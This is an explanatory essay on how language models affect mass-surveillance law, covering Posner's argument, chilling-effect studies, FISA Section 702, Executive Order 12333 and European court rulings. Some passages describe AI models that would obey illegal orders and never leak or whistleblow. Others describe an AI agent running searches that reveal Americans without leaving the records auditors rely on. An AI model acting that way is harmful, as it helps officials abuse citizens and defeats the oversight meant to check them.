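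People also disagree about when surveillance begins. The National Research Council's test was whether data was stored for more than a few hours. A Pentagon rule quoted in *Surveillance by Algorithm*, on Schneier on Security, set a later point, when the data had been "processed into intelligible form". James Clapper, when he was Director of National Intelligence, compared the NSA's stored data to a library where people open very few of the books.

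Language models complicate both ideas. Transcription software makes a call intelligible, so on a plain reading of the Pentagon rule, an agency that transcribed every call would have collected every call, even if nobody read the transcripts. A model can also read and summarise every book in Clapper's library.

### Posner's argument

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, defended machine reading after the press revealed that the NSA had been monitoring Americans without following the usual surveillance law. The argument of Posner (2005), in *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis*, has six steps, the first of which he left unstated:

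1. People lose privacy only when a sentient being learns something about them.
2. A computer is not a sentient being.
3. A computer that sifts through people's messages therefore does not invade their privacy.
4. The sifting even protects privacy, because it keeps most messages from ever reaching an intelligence officer.
5. The only valid reason to stop officers reading the rest is the fear that officials will use them to blackmail or intimidate political opponents.
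6. That danger is remote, because American government leaks so much that the public would soon find out.

Posner concluded that the government was entitled to the data, but only to protect national security. The Canadian law professor Ian Kerr disagreed, but wrote that most judges and scholars who had considered the question agreed with Posner. *Schrödinger's Robot* (Kerr, 2019) quotes a blunter version from 2008, in which Posner wrote that "only the human search should raise constitutional or other legal issues".

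The argument fits the software of 2005 better than today's. Posner described computers that searched for names, addresses and phone numbers. Such a search reveals little about the messages it passes over, but a language model can summarise those messages too. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, has pointed out that a smarter observer, human or machine, picks up more and subtler information about people. Step 4 is therefore true only if the agency discards the model's inferences about everyone else.

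### Action without a reader

Kerr rejects the first step. He argues that people lose privacy when someone or something else gains knowledge of them, and that a machine can gain this knowledge without being conscious. In his view, it can form reliable beliefs about a person and act on those beliefs in ways that affect the person's life.

Suppose a model reads a man's messages and classifies him as a supporter of a banned group, and a second program then blocks him from buying a train ticket. The state has punished him for what he wrote, although no official has read it. A defender of Posner could reply that the harm lies in the refusal, so the law should restrict automatic decisions and not machine reading. That position is coherent, but anyone who holds it has to accept that the lack of a human reader did not protect the man.

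Macnish (2018), in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World*, accepts more of Posner's argument but still objects to bulk collection. Philosophers disagree about whether people lose privacy when they lose control of private information, as Julie Inness holds, or only when someone accesses it, as Macnish holds. If he leaves his diary in a café for half an hour and a stranger looks after it without opening it, he has lost control of it but has lost no privacy.

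The stranger could still hurt him by pretending to have read the diary and demanding £100,000 to keep quiet, which would frighten him as much as if she had read it. Macnish adds that whoever controls the information decides how to use it and benefits from it, while the person it describes suffers the harm. He thinks seizing control of someone's information can therefore do more harm than reading it.

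The person who controls a state can change. A man might tell a friend on the phone that he is gay, under a government that has no interest in this. If that government keeps a summary of the call, a later one that persecutes gay people can find him with a single search. Audio recordings carry the same risk, but the new government would have to process them first. This objection is to storage, so an agency could largely meet it by deleting what its software produces about people it has no reason to investigate.

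### Whether people censor themselves

People who believe the state reads their messages may avoid saying lawful things, which researchers call a chilling effect. The Snowden disclosures of June 2013 suddenly made millions of people aware of surveillance, so several studies used them as a natural experiment.

*Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main studies. Jonathon Penney compared traffic to 48 privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles before and after Snowden's 2013 disclosures, using more than 81 million page views. The Cato Institute's *The Surveillance State's First Amendment Problem is No Longer Theoretical* reports a lasting 20% fall in traffic to the terrorism-related articles. Marthews and Tucker examined Google searches in 41 countries and found a significant fall for terms that were personally sensitive or might interest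 a government.

These studies measured what people did, which is better evidence than asking them how they felt. But some people may have switched to other services, since use of DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises more privacy, jumped in the same month. In *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, Penney writes that tens of millions of people were affected, but page views don't measure how many people stayed away.

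Researchers have used surveys and experiments to study who changes their behaviour under surveillance. The Intercept (2016) cited a PEN America study in which one writer in six reported having curbed what they wrote. Reason (2016), an American magazine, described an experiment by Elizabeth Stoycheff on whether people would comment online about US airstrikes. Even people who thought surveillance was necessary and believed most Americans shared their opinion of the airstrikes were less willing to comment.

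Festic and colleagues ran a longer experiment with 827 internet users in German-speaking Switzerland. They prompted each participant 19 times over six weeks, each time randomly choosing whether to show an account of automated data collection. People felt less comfortable searching, giving opinions and disclosing personal information when their exposure was higher than usual for them. But people who saw more accounts overall were not reliably less comfortable than people who saw fewer. The effect may therefore wear off quickly. The experiment also measured comfort rather than what people went on to write.

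The stakes are higher in an authoritarian state. Karpa (2026) surveyed 5,025 people in Kazakhstan for *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*. Before answering, one group read that the government might be able to access information about their online activity, another read that encryption protected their answers, and a control group read neither. The surveillance reminder lowered the response rate on sensitive political questions by 3.3 percentage points. The rate fell by 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media, who tend to know more about which topics are dangerous, and by 0.9 among everyone else. Mentioning encryption made no detectable difference.

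Not every study finds an effect. Festic and colleagues list an experiment on 500 mostly female Austrian students in which learning about data collection did not significantly change behaviour. They also list a survey of 504 people in Hong Kong, which found that the national security law had no direct chilling effect on political expression on Facebook. Opponents of the government feared the law more, but responded by protecting their privacy and becoming more politically active.

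No participants in these studies were told that a language model was reading their private messages. The nearest evidence comes from *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024), which reports four experiments with 1,195 participants in total. In three of them, people felt they had less autonomy under an algorithm than under a human observer, and in the two that measured resistance, they were more inclined to resist the algorithm. The settings included generating ideas and imagining a job in a call centre, where the observer also judged people's work, so the results may not apply to surveillance by secret police. They are still evidence against the idea that people would mind less if they knew that only software was watching.

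But chilling effects depend on what people believe. A secret system inhibits nobody until someone reveals it, and a government could frighten people with a system that doesn't exist. The studies therefore don't refute Posner's claim that the reading itself is harmless, but they show that he left out a harm that can arise before any officer sees a message.

That harm could grow over decades in ways no six-week experiment would detect. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026) gives the example of same-sex relationships, which many people came to accept as moral while they were still illegal. This could happen only because some people broke the law and others saw that nothing bad came of it. If software had reported every such couple, the law might have lasted much longer.

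### Three test cases

In the first case, a state transcribes every call but nobody searches the transcripts. In the second, a model reads every message in the country and shows officials one message a year. In the third, a model on each person's phone checks the messages on it and reports only those that match what the state is looking for.

None of the writers above discussed exactly these cases, but their arguments imply answers to the question of who has lost privacy:

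| Case | If only a human reader counts | If losing control counts | If software that draws conclusions counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts that nobody searches | Nobody | Everyone who made a call | Probably nobody yet |
| One message reported a year | The people in that message | Everyone who sent a message | Everyone who sent a message |
| A model on the phone | The people in reported messages | Everyone whose phone runs it | Everyone whose phone runs it |

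**Unsearched transcripts.** Posner's view implies that a state may transcribe its whole population's calls and keep the text forever, while Inness's implies that millions of people would then have lost privacy even though nobody had learned anything about them. Macnish's position seems the most convincing. The callers still have their privacy, but the state has put them at risk, and the risk grows the longer it keeps the transcripts.

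*Filtered dragnet* is a legal scholar's term for a search that scans everyone's data but reveals only probable evidence of a crime. *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (2024) compares it to an imaginary device that Justice William Brennan described in a dissent after the Supreme Court approved drug-sniffing dogs. Police could point the device at people and learn only whether they were carrying cocaine.

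The article argues that such searches can improve privacy, because police need to question or search fewer innocent people. It also warns of tyranny, because if nearly everyone has broken some law and the state can detect every offence, officials can choose whom to punish. It proposes allowing these searches only if police use them even-handedly, and limiting arrests to serious crimes.

Under the article's standard, police are supposed to learn nothing until guilt is probable, so a model that looks for people planning attacks would fail if only 1% of its flags were right. A model that reports just one message a year might be accurate enough, but it could still do harm. That message could expose a bomb plot or an opposition leader's affair, depending on what officials told the model to look for, and they could change that instruction in a minute.

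If a model on each phone scans messages and sends the state only the matches, a rule against bulk collection would not cover the system. Yet software run on the state's behalf has still examined everyone's messages, and the phone's owner can't choose what it looks for. A definition of mass surveillance that ignores this would let a state avoid the term by moving its software from a data centre to people's phones.

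It makes more sense to call all three systems mass surveillance, because each runs the state's software on the communications of people the state has not singled out. Someone can accept that label and still defend one of the systems. For instance, they might support scanning phones for images of child abuse but oppose keeping transcripts of every call, because a later government could search the transcripts for anything.

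### High cost as a safeguard

Brazeal argues that in the past, the cost of human labour and the difficulty of storing and using information kept states from monitoring everyone. These limits applied however surveillance was defined. Even Jeremy Bentham, who imagined the panopticon, a prison in which inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching, assumed that the prison couldn't afford a guard for each inmate.

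Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, put prices on this protection. They estimated that following a car covertly with five agents in five cars cost $275 an hour. Over 28 days, using a radio beeper and one car cost about $105 an hour, and a GPS tracker cost 36 cents an hour, mostly for the agents' time in fitting and removing it. The total for 28 days fell by a factor of 770, from $184,800 with five cars to $240 with GPS.

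They proposed that a new technique should count as violating people's reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs a tenth or less of what the older one did. The law would then replace the protection that high cost used to provide. They wrote the rule for location tracking, but machine listening would easily meet it because it costs about 1/240 of the lowest wage for a human listener.

Bankston and Soltani admit that the tenfold threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Because they compare each technique with the previous generation, five successive threefold cuts in cost would make surveillance 243 times cheaper without breaking the rule. Critics could also object that the rule punishes the police for being efficient. Bankston and Soltani answer that efficiency is welcome, but that a sudden large increase in police power needs new legal limits.

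Posner seems to have thought that scale mattered. In a 2007 judgment that Bankston and Soltani quote, he declined to rule out a constitutional objection to tracking every vehicle by GPS, even if the tracking merely replaced 10 million police officers. This is hard to reconcile with his view that machines can process everyone's data without raising any legal issue.

### Staff who would not leak

Human staff can also refuse orders or tell a journalist about them. The public learned about Unit 8200's archive of Palestinian calls largely from people inside Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and about the NSA's programmes from Edward Snowden.

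Barak argues that AI could remove this check. Authoritarian governments have always needed a large, obedient bureaucracy, and the KGB repeatedly purged its own staff to keep them loyal. An AI workforce would be loyal to whoever trained or instructed it, and he expects that it would "not leak, whistleblow, or disobey an illegal order".

He gives the example of a tax authority staffed by AI, whose leaders order investigations of their political enemies. Even a well-behaved model might not detect the pattern, because each copy would process only its own case. A human inspector who reads the news at home may notice that everyone under investigation belongs to the same party.

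If Barak is right, the last step of Posner's argument fails, because he relied on leaks to expose officials who misused private data. A surveillance system would still need some people, including engineers and the analysts who check what it flags. But with a selective filter, a few hundred analysts could be enough, whereas the Stasi had tens of thousands of employees. The government would have far fewer people to keep quiet, and it could choose them more carefully.

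The main reply is that machines are easier to supervise. Barak himself writes that AI can scale up oversight as well as surveillance. Software can log every instruction an official gives a model, every message the model processes and every answer it produces. An inspector could search the instructions for the names of journalists, or compare all the tax investigations to find a pattern that does not appear in the cases handled by any single copy of the model. An inspector cannot check human listeners this way, since they may repeat a neighbour's secret without leaving any record.

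But the agency that runs the model usually also controls the log. A state can forbid logging, as Russia did for its SORM equipment. A log also can't show motive. If an official asks for everyone who plans to attend a march, the record will look the same whether he wants to protect the marchers or arrest them. Someone outside the agency would have to see the log and be free to ask him why he wanted the names, which is difficult when the system is secret.

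## United States law and the rules written for human analysts

American law already provides for some outside checking of this kind. When an analyst searches one large class of intercepted communications for an American, the agency must record the search term, and the Justice Department and a special court can examine the record. These rules were written for searches in which a person decides whom to look for and then types in a name, phone number or email address, but a language model can find someone without that step.

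### What the Fourth Amendment covers

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. In 1967 the Supreme Court ruled that electronic eavesdropping on a phone call counts as a search, so the government normally needs a warrant to intercept calls inside the country. For intelligence work, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) set up a special court that issues orders instead. The court must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one.

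These individual orders do not permit bulk collection, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The agencies used them against an estimated 606 targets in 2025, including 49 "US persons", who are chiefly citizens and permanent residents. An agency that transcribed every domestic phone call would therefore be breaking the law, even if transcription cost very little.

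The Fourth Amendment gives foreigners abroad little protection. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that it did not apply when American agents searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico.

Purchased data largely escapes it too. In the 1970s the court held that people can't expect privacy in the information they give to a bank or a phone company. It narrowed that rule in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), ruling that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location history from a phone company. But that case concerned records the police had forced a company to hand over. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think the ruling required a warrant for commercially available data, which may include the same person's movements, collected by a broker through a weather app.

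Faiza Patel (2026) warned in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* that commercial language models give the Pentagon a powerful surveillance tool that it could use against Americans. The data on sale is mostly metadata, as she notes in Just Security, but it could supply context that an intercepted message lacks.

### Section 702 and its foreign targets

Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, lets agencies obtain the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a court order for each person. The agencies must choose each target and have reason to expect that the person has foreign intelligence information or will communicate it. They don't have to suspect the target of wrongdoing. The Brennan Center's *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act* (2026) gives the example of a journalist in London whose sources in the British government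 might tell him something about relations with the United States.

If that journalist has a sister in Boston, the agency also gets her messages to him. The government calls this incidental collection. The NSA has always refused to say how many Americans' communications it collects this way.

Each year, the FISA court reviews the agencies' procedures for choosing targets and searching the data. It also reviews the minimisation rules, which protect Americans by limiting how long agencies keep their communications and how agencies share them. The court has no part in choosing individual targets.

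Any search of the data must be "reasonably likely to retrieve foreign intelligence information". When the FBI searches for an American, the person searching must also write a justification and get a supervisor or lawyer to approve it, and the Justice Department must audit the search within 180 days. Since 2024 the law has mostly barred the FBI from searching the data solely for evidence of a crime.

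ODNI publishes these figures each year:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign targets (estimated) | 268,590 | 291,824 | 349,823 |
| FBI search terms for Americans | 57,094 | 5,518 | 7,413 |
| Search terms for Americans at the NSA, CIA and National Counterterrorism Center | 3,755 | 7,845 | 7,724 |

The FBI's years run from December to November. The NSA counts terms it has approved, even if nobody uses them. One American may account for several terms, such as a name, a passport number and two email addresses.

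Faiza Patel argues that AI could help the NSA choose far more targets, which would lead it to collect more Americans' communications. The number of targets rose by 20% in 2025, but it has risen almost every year since the government began publishing it, so the increase is not evidence that AI was responsible. More worryingly, she argues that the public might not notice the effect on Americans without a count of those affected.

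### Executive Order 12333 and bulk collection abroad

Section 702 does not permit bulk collection either. The agencies collect in bulk under Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981 and which governs much of their interception outside the United States. One example is the NSA's recording of phone calls in the Bahamas.

No court supervises this collection. The agencies write their own rules for it, with the Attorney General's approval, and the annual statistics on Section 702 don't include it. The rules for handling Americans' communications resemble those under Section 702 but are generally weaker. The FBI, for example, needs only a "valid purpose" to search the data for an American, and doesn't have to follow Section 702's specific procedures.

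A later order, which President Biden signed in 2022, limits bulk collection to six purposes, including countering terrorism, espionage and cyberattacks. It also requires agencies to prefer targeted collection where that would work. These are real limits, but the purposes are broad and a president can change them without Congress's approval.

This makes Executive Order 12333 the most likely legal basis for an American version of the weak claim. An agency that already holds a foreign country's calls in bulk could use a small language model to screen them all and pass a few to analysts. The order contains no general ban on this. The model would also screen calls from Americans to that country.

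### A lapsed law that still operates

Section 702 was always temporary, and it lapsed on 12 June 2026 after Congress failed to renew it. Members disagreed about whether the agencies should need a warrant to search the collected communications for Americans. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Democratic support for renewal then collapsed after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist and mortgage official, to lead ODNI temporarily.

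Collection has continued because the FISA court approved another year of it in March. The Brennan Center calculates that this approval runs until 17 March 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders stay in force until they expire, and companies must keep complying with them. A company that refuses a valid order faces fines of $250,000 a day, according to the Brennan Center.

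After that, unless Congress acts, the agencies will generally need an individual order for each target whose communications they collect inside the United States. In 2025 they had 577 times as many targets under Section 702 as under individual orders, so they would have to give up most of them or find another way to reach them. In June two senior Republican senators asked the Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, to have the intelligence agencies look for alternatives and, if necessary, draft an executive order to fill the gap. Letting the law lapse could therefore move some surveillance into a system that involves no court.

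Supporters hoped to restore Section 702 before Democrats take control of Congress in January. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reported on a plan to do this through the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. The campaign group Demand Progress and 26 others opposed the plan in a letter, announced in Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026). On 18 November, negotiators from the two chambers had still not agreed whether to include Section 702 in the bill. The question was still open on 4 December, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), so there was no agreed warrant rule either.

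Under the main reform proposals, an agency could still check whether an American appears in the data, but it would need a court order to read the contents of that person's messages. It would not need the order in an emergency, with the person's consent, or when tracing the targets of a cyberattack. In 2024 the House rejected a warrant requirement by one vote.

These proposals would need to settle whether a language model's reading counts as access. Suppose a model reads a million messages to answer an analyst's question and shows him only a summary. If the model's reading counts, the agency may need an order for every American whose messages the model read. If only the analyst's reading counts, as Posner would presumably have argued, the agency could learn a great deal about Americans without asking a judge. Even the strictest proposal would protect only US persons, so a model could read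 foreigners' messages without a warrant.

### Keeping data for longer

In Just Security, Faiza Patel argues that language models weaken three of the rules meant to protect Americans in both kinds of collection. One rule generally requires agencies to delete Americans' communications after five years, unless a senior official determines in writing that keeping them serves a foreign intelligence purpose.

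Suppose a student in Chicago has exchanged 300 emails with an economist in Nairobi whom the NSA is targeting. No analyst has had time to open them, so they are due for deletion. A model could read all 300 in seconds and write a plausible paragraph on how each one helps explain Kenya's trade policy. If it did this for 100,000 emails, an official who spent one minute checking each paragraph would need almost 1,700 hours, most of a working year, and would probably start approving them in batches.

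Analysts may also keep more material themselves, in case a better model later finds something in it. The old limit on retention worked partly because analysts had no time to justify keeping everything.

The law contains one obstacle to this. Information about a US person has to be *necessary* to foreign intelligence, while information about foreigners only has to relate to it. The FISA court enforced the stricter test in February 2025, when it rejected a plan to use Section 702 against drug trafficking because the NSA's and CIA's procedures did not spell that test out. It approved the plan in April, after the government amended the procedures. But a model can easily label an email necessary, and the court doesn't review each label.

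### Naming people whose names are hidden

When an agency shares a report based on intercepts, it usually masks an American's name by replacing it with a phrase such as "a US person". A reader who needs the name has to ask for it and explain why, and the agency records the request. In 2025 the NSA revealed 24,487 identities to other agencies that had asked for them, almost twice as many as in 2024. ODNI attributes the increase to one report about foreign hackers and American infrastructure.

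Faiza Patel objects that a model might work out the name from the rest of the report. For example, a report might describe a target in Dubai discussing "a US person" who makes drone parts in Ohio and spoke at a trade fair there in May. A model with web search might name her within a minute. Nobody would have asked the NSA for her identity, so the agency would have no request to refuse or record. The name could even turn up in the answer to a different question, when the analyst had not wanted it.

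Masking was never perfect, since any reader with a search engine could do the same for this report, but a model can now try it on every report at almost no cost. Lermen and colleagues' results with forum users show that this is realistic when the text contains plenty of details. A paragraph in an intelligence report contains fewer, but the model could compare many reports about the same person or consult purchased data.

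### Searching without a name

The rules on searching depend most heavily on what an analyst types, because auditors work from the recorded search terms.

A model can search by meaning instead. Suppose an analyst asks who is organising a protest outside an embassy in Washington. The model might find a message in which an American woman tells her cousin in Beirut, "I've told everyone to be on the steps by noon." She never used the word "protest", and the analyst never entered her name, number or address. The extra protections for Americans might therefore not apply, even though the search returned an American's message. An AI agent could also devise dozens of further searches by itself. According to Faiza Patel, the model gets round limits on reaching particular Americans' information "by accessing all Americans' information".

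The general rule that any search must be likely to find foreign intelligence would still apply. A question about a purely domestic protest should fail that test. But the embassy makes it easy to claim a foreign connection, and the auditors might never examine that claim if no search for an American is recorded.

Her argument on searching is the strongest of the three because much simpler software has already raised a similar problem. The FBI's Advanced Filter Function let staff pick a case file or an account from a menu and view the communications of people in contact with foreign targets. The Justice Department concluded that choosing such a person was a search of the raw data. The government also lacked the records to tell whether staff had followed the rules, and the FBI eventually switched the tool off, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that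 could soon lapse* (2026).

The problem then seems to have returned. The FISA court's ruling of 17 March 2026 is secret, but press reports say the judge objected to filters that narrow a search about a foreign target to one American's communications. The judge reportedly held that applying such a filter turns the search into a search for an American, and that the agencies must redesign their tools. The Brennan Center cites reports that the NSA and CIA, as well as the FBI, were using such filters. Unclassified government talking points confirm only that the court found possible "deficiencies" in certain technical capabilities.

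If the reports are right, the court considered what the software did with the data, not just what someone typed. The same reasoning could cover a language model that finds the woman in Washington without being given her name. But it would be hard to apply, because a menu choice happens at a definite moment, while a model may process thousands of people's messages to answer one question.

Outsiders can't settle this, because the government hasn't released the opinion. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reported in September that the government had missed its 180-day deadline to complete a declassification review. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's ruling from the previous year, *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025), came out after 178 days. EPIC, a privacy group, sued for the new opinion on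 24 November. If the court has ever considered how language models fit the rules, that analysis is classified too, so there is no public proof that agencies use language models on Section 702 data in the ways Faiza Patel describes.

### The case for trusting the current system

The government mainly argues that Section 702 is exceptionally useful. McDaniel (2026) reported in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that officials say more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it. The agencies have also used it to investigate cyberattacks, spies and fentanyl traffickers. They oppose a warrant rule because they think it would slow urgent investigations and stop analysts from following hunches.

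The 60% figure is a good reason to keep collecting foreigners' communications, but it doesn't show how often a search for an American produced anything valuable. Official evidence on that question conflicts. In 2023 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency, found "little justification" for the value of close to 5 million FBI searches between 2019 and 2022. In its 2026 report, the board judged that such searches still have "significant national security value". President Trump fired all three of the board's Democratic members between the two reports, which makes the later judgement less persuasive.

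Supporters also point to oversight. Justice Department lawyers review every target the NSA chooses, and the agencies must report every violation they identify to the court and to Congress. The FISA court can limit or end the collection if it is dissatisfied. House Intelligence Committee Democrats say Congress made more than 50 reforms in 2024, partly to improve the FBI's poor record.

The FBI's own figures suggest that the reforms worked. Its searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, a drop of 94%. Just over half of the 2025 search terms concerned people the bureau was already investigating, and about a tenth were mainly meant to protect the person searched for, such as a possible victim of hacking. The bureau may also overcount, because if one term in a batch of 50 concerns an American, it counts all 50.

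But the count leaves out searches made through the Advanced Filter Function. The Justice Department discovered the problem in August 2024 and took months to have the tool shut down. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center, told Congress that the true number may be much higher. Much of the fall is probably real, because it is so large and because the bureau now makes staff choose to include Section 702 data and get approval first. But nobody knows how much of it came from staff using the filter instead.

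Oversight has also weakened. According to the Brennan Center, the administration has closed the FBI office that audited compliance with Section 702. Congress and the court don't do their own audits, so they depend on the executive branch to find and report its own violations. The centre campaigns for a warrant rule, but its point about dependence is hard to dispute, since the official statistics did not include the filter.

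Ordinary courts have also begun to question warrantless searches. In December 2024 a federal judge in New York ruled that the FBI's warrantless searches for information about Agron Hasbajrami had violated the Fourth Amendment. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) examines the ruling, which does not bind other courts. The Supreme Court has never decided whether such searches require a warrant.

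### Using models to enforce the rules

A model that can find an American from the meaning of messages can also recognise that the person is American. An agency could have software label messages that probably involve an American and keep them out of the searchable archive until someone approves access. If an answer relied on an American's messages, the system could log it as a search for that person, whatever the analyst had typed. Another model could try to identify the people whose identities are masked in a draft report, and the agency could remove more details if the model succeeded.

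Auditors would probably need software to check an AI agent's searches. In 2025 the agencies reported about 15,000 search terms for Americans, few enough for lawyers to check by hand. If analysts put a million questions to an agent and it ran 50 searches for each, the auditors would have 50 million searches to examine.

Models could help estimate how many Americans' communications the NSA has collected, a figure the agency has refused to provide. In 2012 its inspector general argued that making such an estimate would violate those Americans' privacy. A model could examine a random sample and report only a total, though people who think machine reading invades privacy would still object.

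These safeguards would make mistakes. A message often gives no sign of the sender's nationality, and an American may write in Arabic from a foreign number. If an archive held 10 million messages from Americans and the filter recognised 95% of them, the filter would leave half a million unprotected. An auditing model could also make the same errors as the model it was checking, as the research on correlated errors suggests.

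The larger obstacle is that an agency has to want these controls, or someone has to impose them. The FBI could have built its filter to record every search for an American in 2024 without AI.

### White House policy and new legislation

In October 2024, the Biden administration issued a framework for AI in national security. It barred agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech, and it required risk assessments for high-impact uses. The government has since rescinded it. Faiza Patel wrote in July 2026 that she expected "whatever replaces it" to include risk assessments too.

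Restoring the old framework would not solve the problems she describes, because it never addressed how models affect the rules on retention, masking and searching. One president set its restraints through executive policy and the next removed them, whereas a law would be harder to undo.

The Brennan Center supports the Government Surveillance Reform Act. The 2023 version would have required a warrant to search Section 702 data for Americans, and would have stopped agencies from getting round warrant rules by buying Americans' data. Those changes would help whether or not an agency used AI. But a warrant rule that applies only when someone searches for a particular American might not cover a model that finds her messages by their meaning.

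Faiza Patel therefore wants Congress to regulate the models directly. Agencies would have to disclose how they train the models, how well the models perform and how they affect Americans. They would also have to show that the existing rules still work when a model does the searching. One way to test this would be to plant messages from invented Americans in a copy of the archive and have analysts ask the model ordinary questions. Inspectors could then count how often the model revealed one of the invented people without leaving a record of a search.

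## Law in the United Kingdom, Europe and other states

American rules depend heavily on what an analyst searches for, whereas European human-rights courts treat intercepting and storing a message as an interference with privacy even if nobody ever searches for it. This gives the courts a basis for regulating an AI model that processes every message, although no published judgment seems to have dealt with one yet.

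### Four stages of intrusion

The European Court of Human Rights applies the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries, including the United Kingdom. Article 8 protects private life and correspondence. On 25 May 2021 the court's Grand Chamber, its highest level, decided two cases on bulk interception, *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021) and *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden* (2021). It divided the process into four stages:

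1. The agency intercepts communications and metadata and keeps them for a time.
2. Software searches them, using selectors such as email addresses or more complex queries.
3. An analyst examines what the search has selected.
4. The agency keeps the results, writes reports and may share the material.

Article 8 applies at every stage, but the court held that the intrusion grows with each one. Intercepting a message and immediately discarding it is a fairly minor interference. Safeguards are most needed towards the end of the process.

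The court allowed bulk interception because it accepted that states need to find threats they don't yet know about, but it required "end-to-end safeguards". An agency must assess at each stage whether its actions are necessary and proportionate. A body independent of the government must authorise the operation at the start, knowing which categories of selectors the agency will use. Before using a selector that belongs to an identifiable person, the agency must record why it needs it and have someone else inside the agency approve it. Independent supervisors must be able to check all this.

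British law failed because a minister alone authorised interception, applications left out the categories of selectors, and selectors tied to individuals needed no prior approval. Sweden, which already had a special court that approved selectors or categories of them, lost on narrower points, such as the lack of a duty to consider people's privacy before sharing material with foreign agencies.

Some critics called the rulings a "grand normalization of mass surveillance", and Verfassungsblog's *Big Brother's Little, More Dangerous Brother* (2021) finds this more accurate than calling them a win for privacy. The critics are right that a state with good enough procedures may now intercept the messages of people it has no reason to suspect. But the procedures have to cover the whole process, so an agency that adds a powerful new kind of analysis can't rely only on the original permission to intercept.

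### Where a language model fits

Sweden's government described its process in six steps. In one of them, between automatic selection and the analyst's work, people and machines processed the material further, including by translating it. The court's four stages do not list this step separately. A language model might now carry it out by transcribing, translating, summarising and assessing everything the agency holds.

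An agency could argue that the model is an elaborate selector and so belongs in the second stage. The third stage begins when "an analyst" first examines the material, and the judges presumably meant a person.

The European Court of Human Rights said that automatic processing of personal data increases the need for safeguards, and that the need is greatest where "information about a particular person will be analysed" or where an analyst examines the content of messages. It mentioned an analyst only in the second case. The court also cited the Venice Commission, a European advisory body of constitutional lawyers, which thought the main interference with privacy occurred when agencies processed or accessed stored data.

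Judges could ask how much information about people a model extracts and what the agency keeps, and may not need to decide whether the model "examines" a message. This is because, as *Not So Grand* (Information Law and Policy Centre, 2021) points out, the Grand Chamber no longer treats access to data as "a separate and further interference". On that approach, a small model that marks each message "relevant" or "not relevant" and keeps nothing about the rejected ones is close to a selector. A model that stores a summary of every call is near the top of the court's scale, because it produces information about particular people.

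If judges treated all automated analysis as examination, even the first filter in a cascade would be hard to defend. The agency would be examining everyone's messages, almost always without a reason connected to the sender, so it would have to argue that a threat to the whole country justified the search.

In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, reviewed a French law that let the government make phone and internet companies run automated analysis on all their users' metadata to detect terrorist threats. The court treated the analysis itself as a particularly serious interference with privacy because it covered everyone. It allowed such analysis only for a limited time, while a country faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable. A court or independent body must be able to review the decision to order the analysis,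 and a person must re-examine any positive result before the state acts against someone.

That judgment is the closest European law comes to an answer. It concerned metadata that companies had to analyse, and judges would probably be at least as strict about the content of calls. But under the judgment the weak claim could still hold during an emergency, and some governments have for many years described the terrorist threat as serious. Human re-examination is also a weaker safeguard if analysts tend to trust the software.

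### Britain's double lock

Britain had already replaced the law when the Strasbourg judges ruled against it (Voorhoof, 2021). Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can issue a bulk interception warrant only if it is proportionate and necessary for national security, though other permitted grounds may also apply. A Judicial Commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, must then approve the minister's decision, an arrangement known as the double lock.

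The main purpose of the warrant must be to obtain communications sent or received by people outside the British Islands (the United Kingdom, the Channel Islands and the Isle of Man), or data about those communications. GCHQ therefore could not use it to transcribe every call within Britain. A different kind of bulk warrant lets the agencies obtain metadata from phone and internet companies, including for domestic calls.

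The Judicial Commissioners belong to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which also inspects the agencies. They considered 27 bulk interception warrants in 2024 and approved them all, according to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). This might mean that the commissioners defer to ministers, or that government lawyers stop weak applications before they reach the commissioners. Across all the powers it oversees, IPCO reported 13 refusals and 93 cases in which the commissioners asked for more information.

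GCHQ may select messages it has collected for examination only as far as the "operational purposes" listed in the warrant require. IPCO found that the agencies list the full range of purposes in the vast majority of their bulk warrants. They have never applied to modify a purpose. IPCO thinks some of the descriptions may be too general, though it accepts that agencies may need the flexibility in a crisis. Broad purposes would matter more with a language model, because an analyst could ask it almost anything and find a listed purpose to justify the query.

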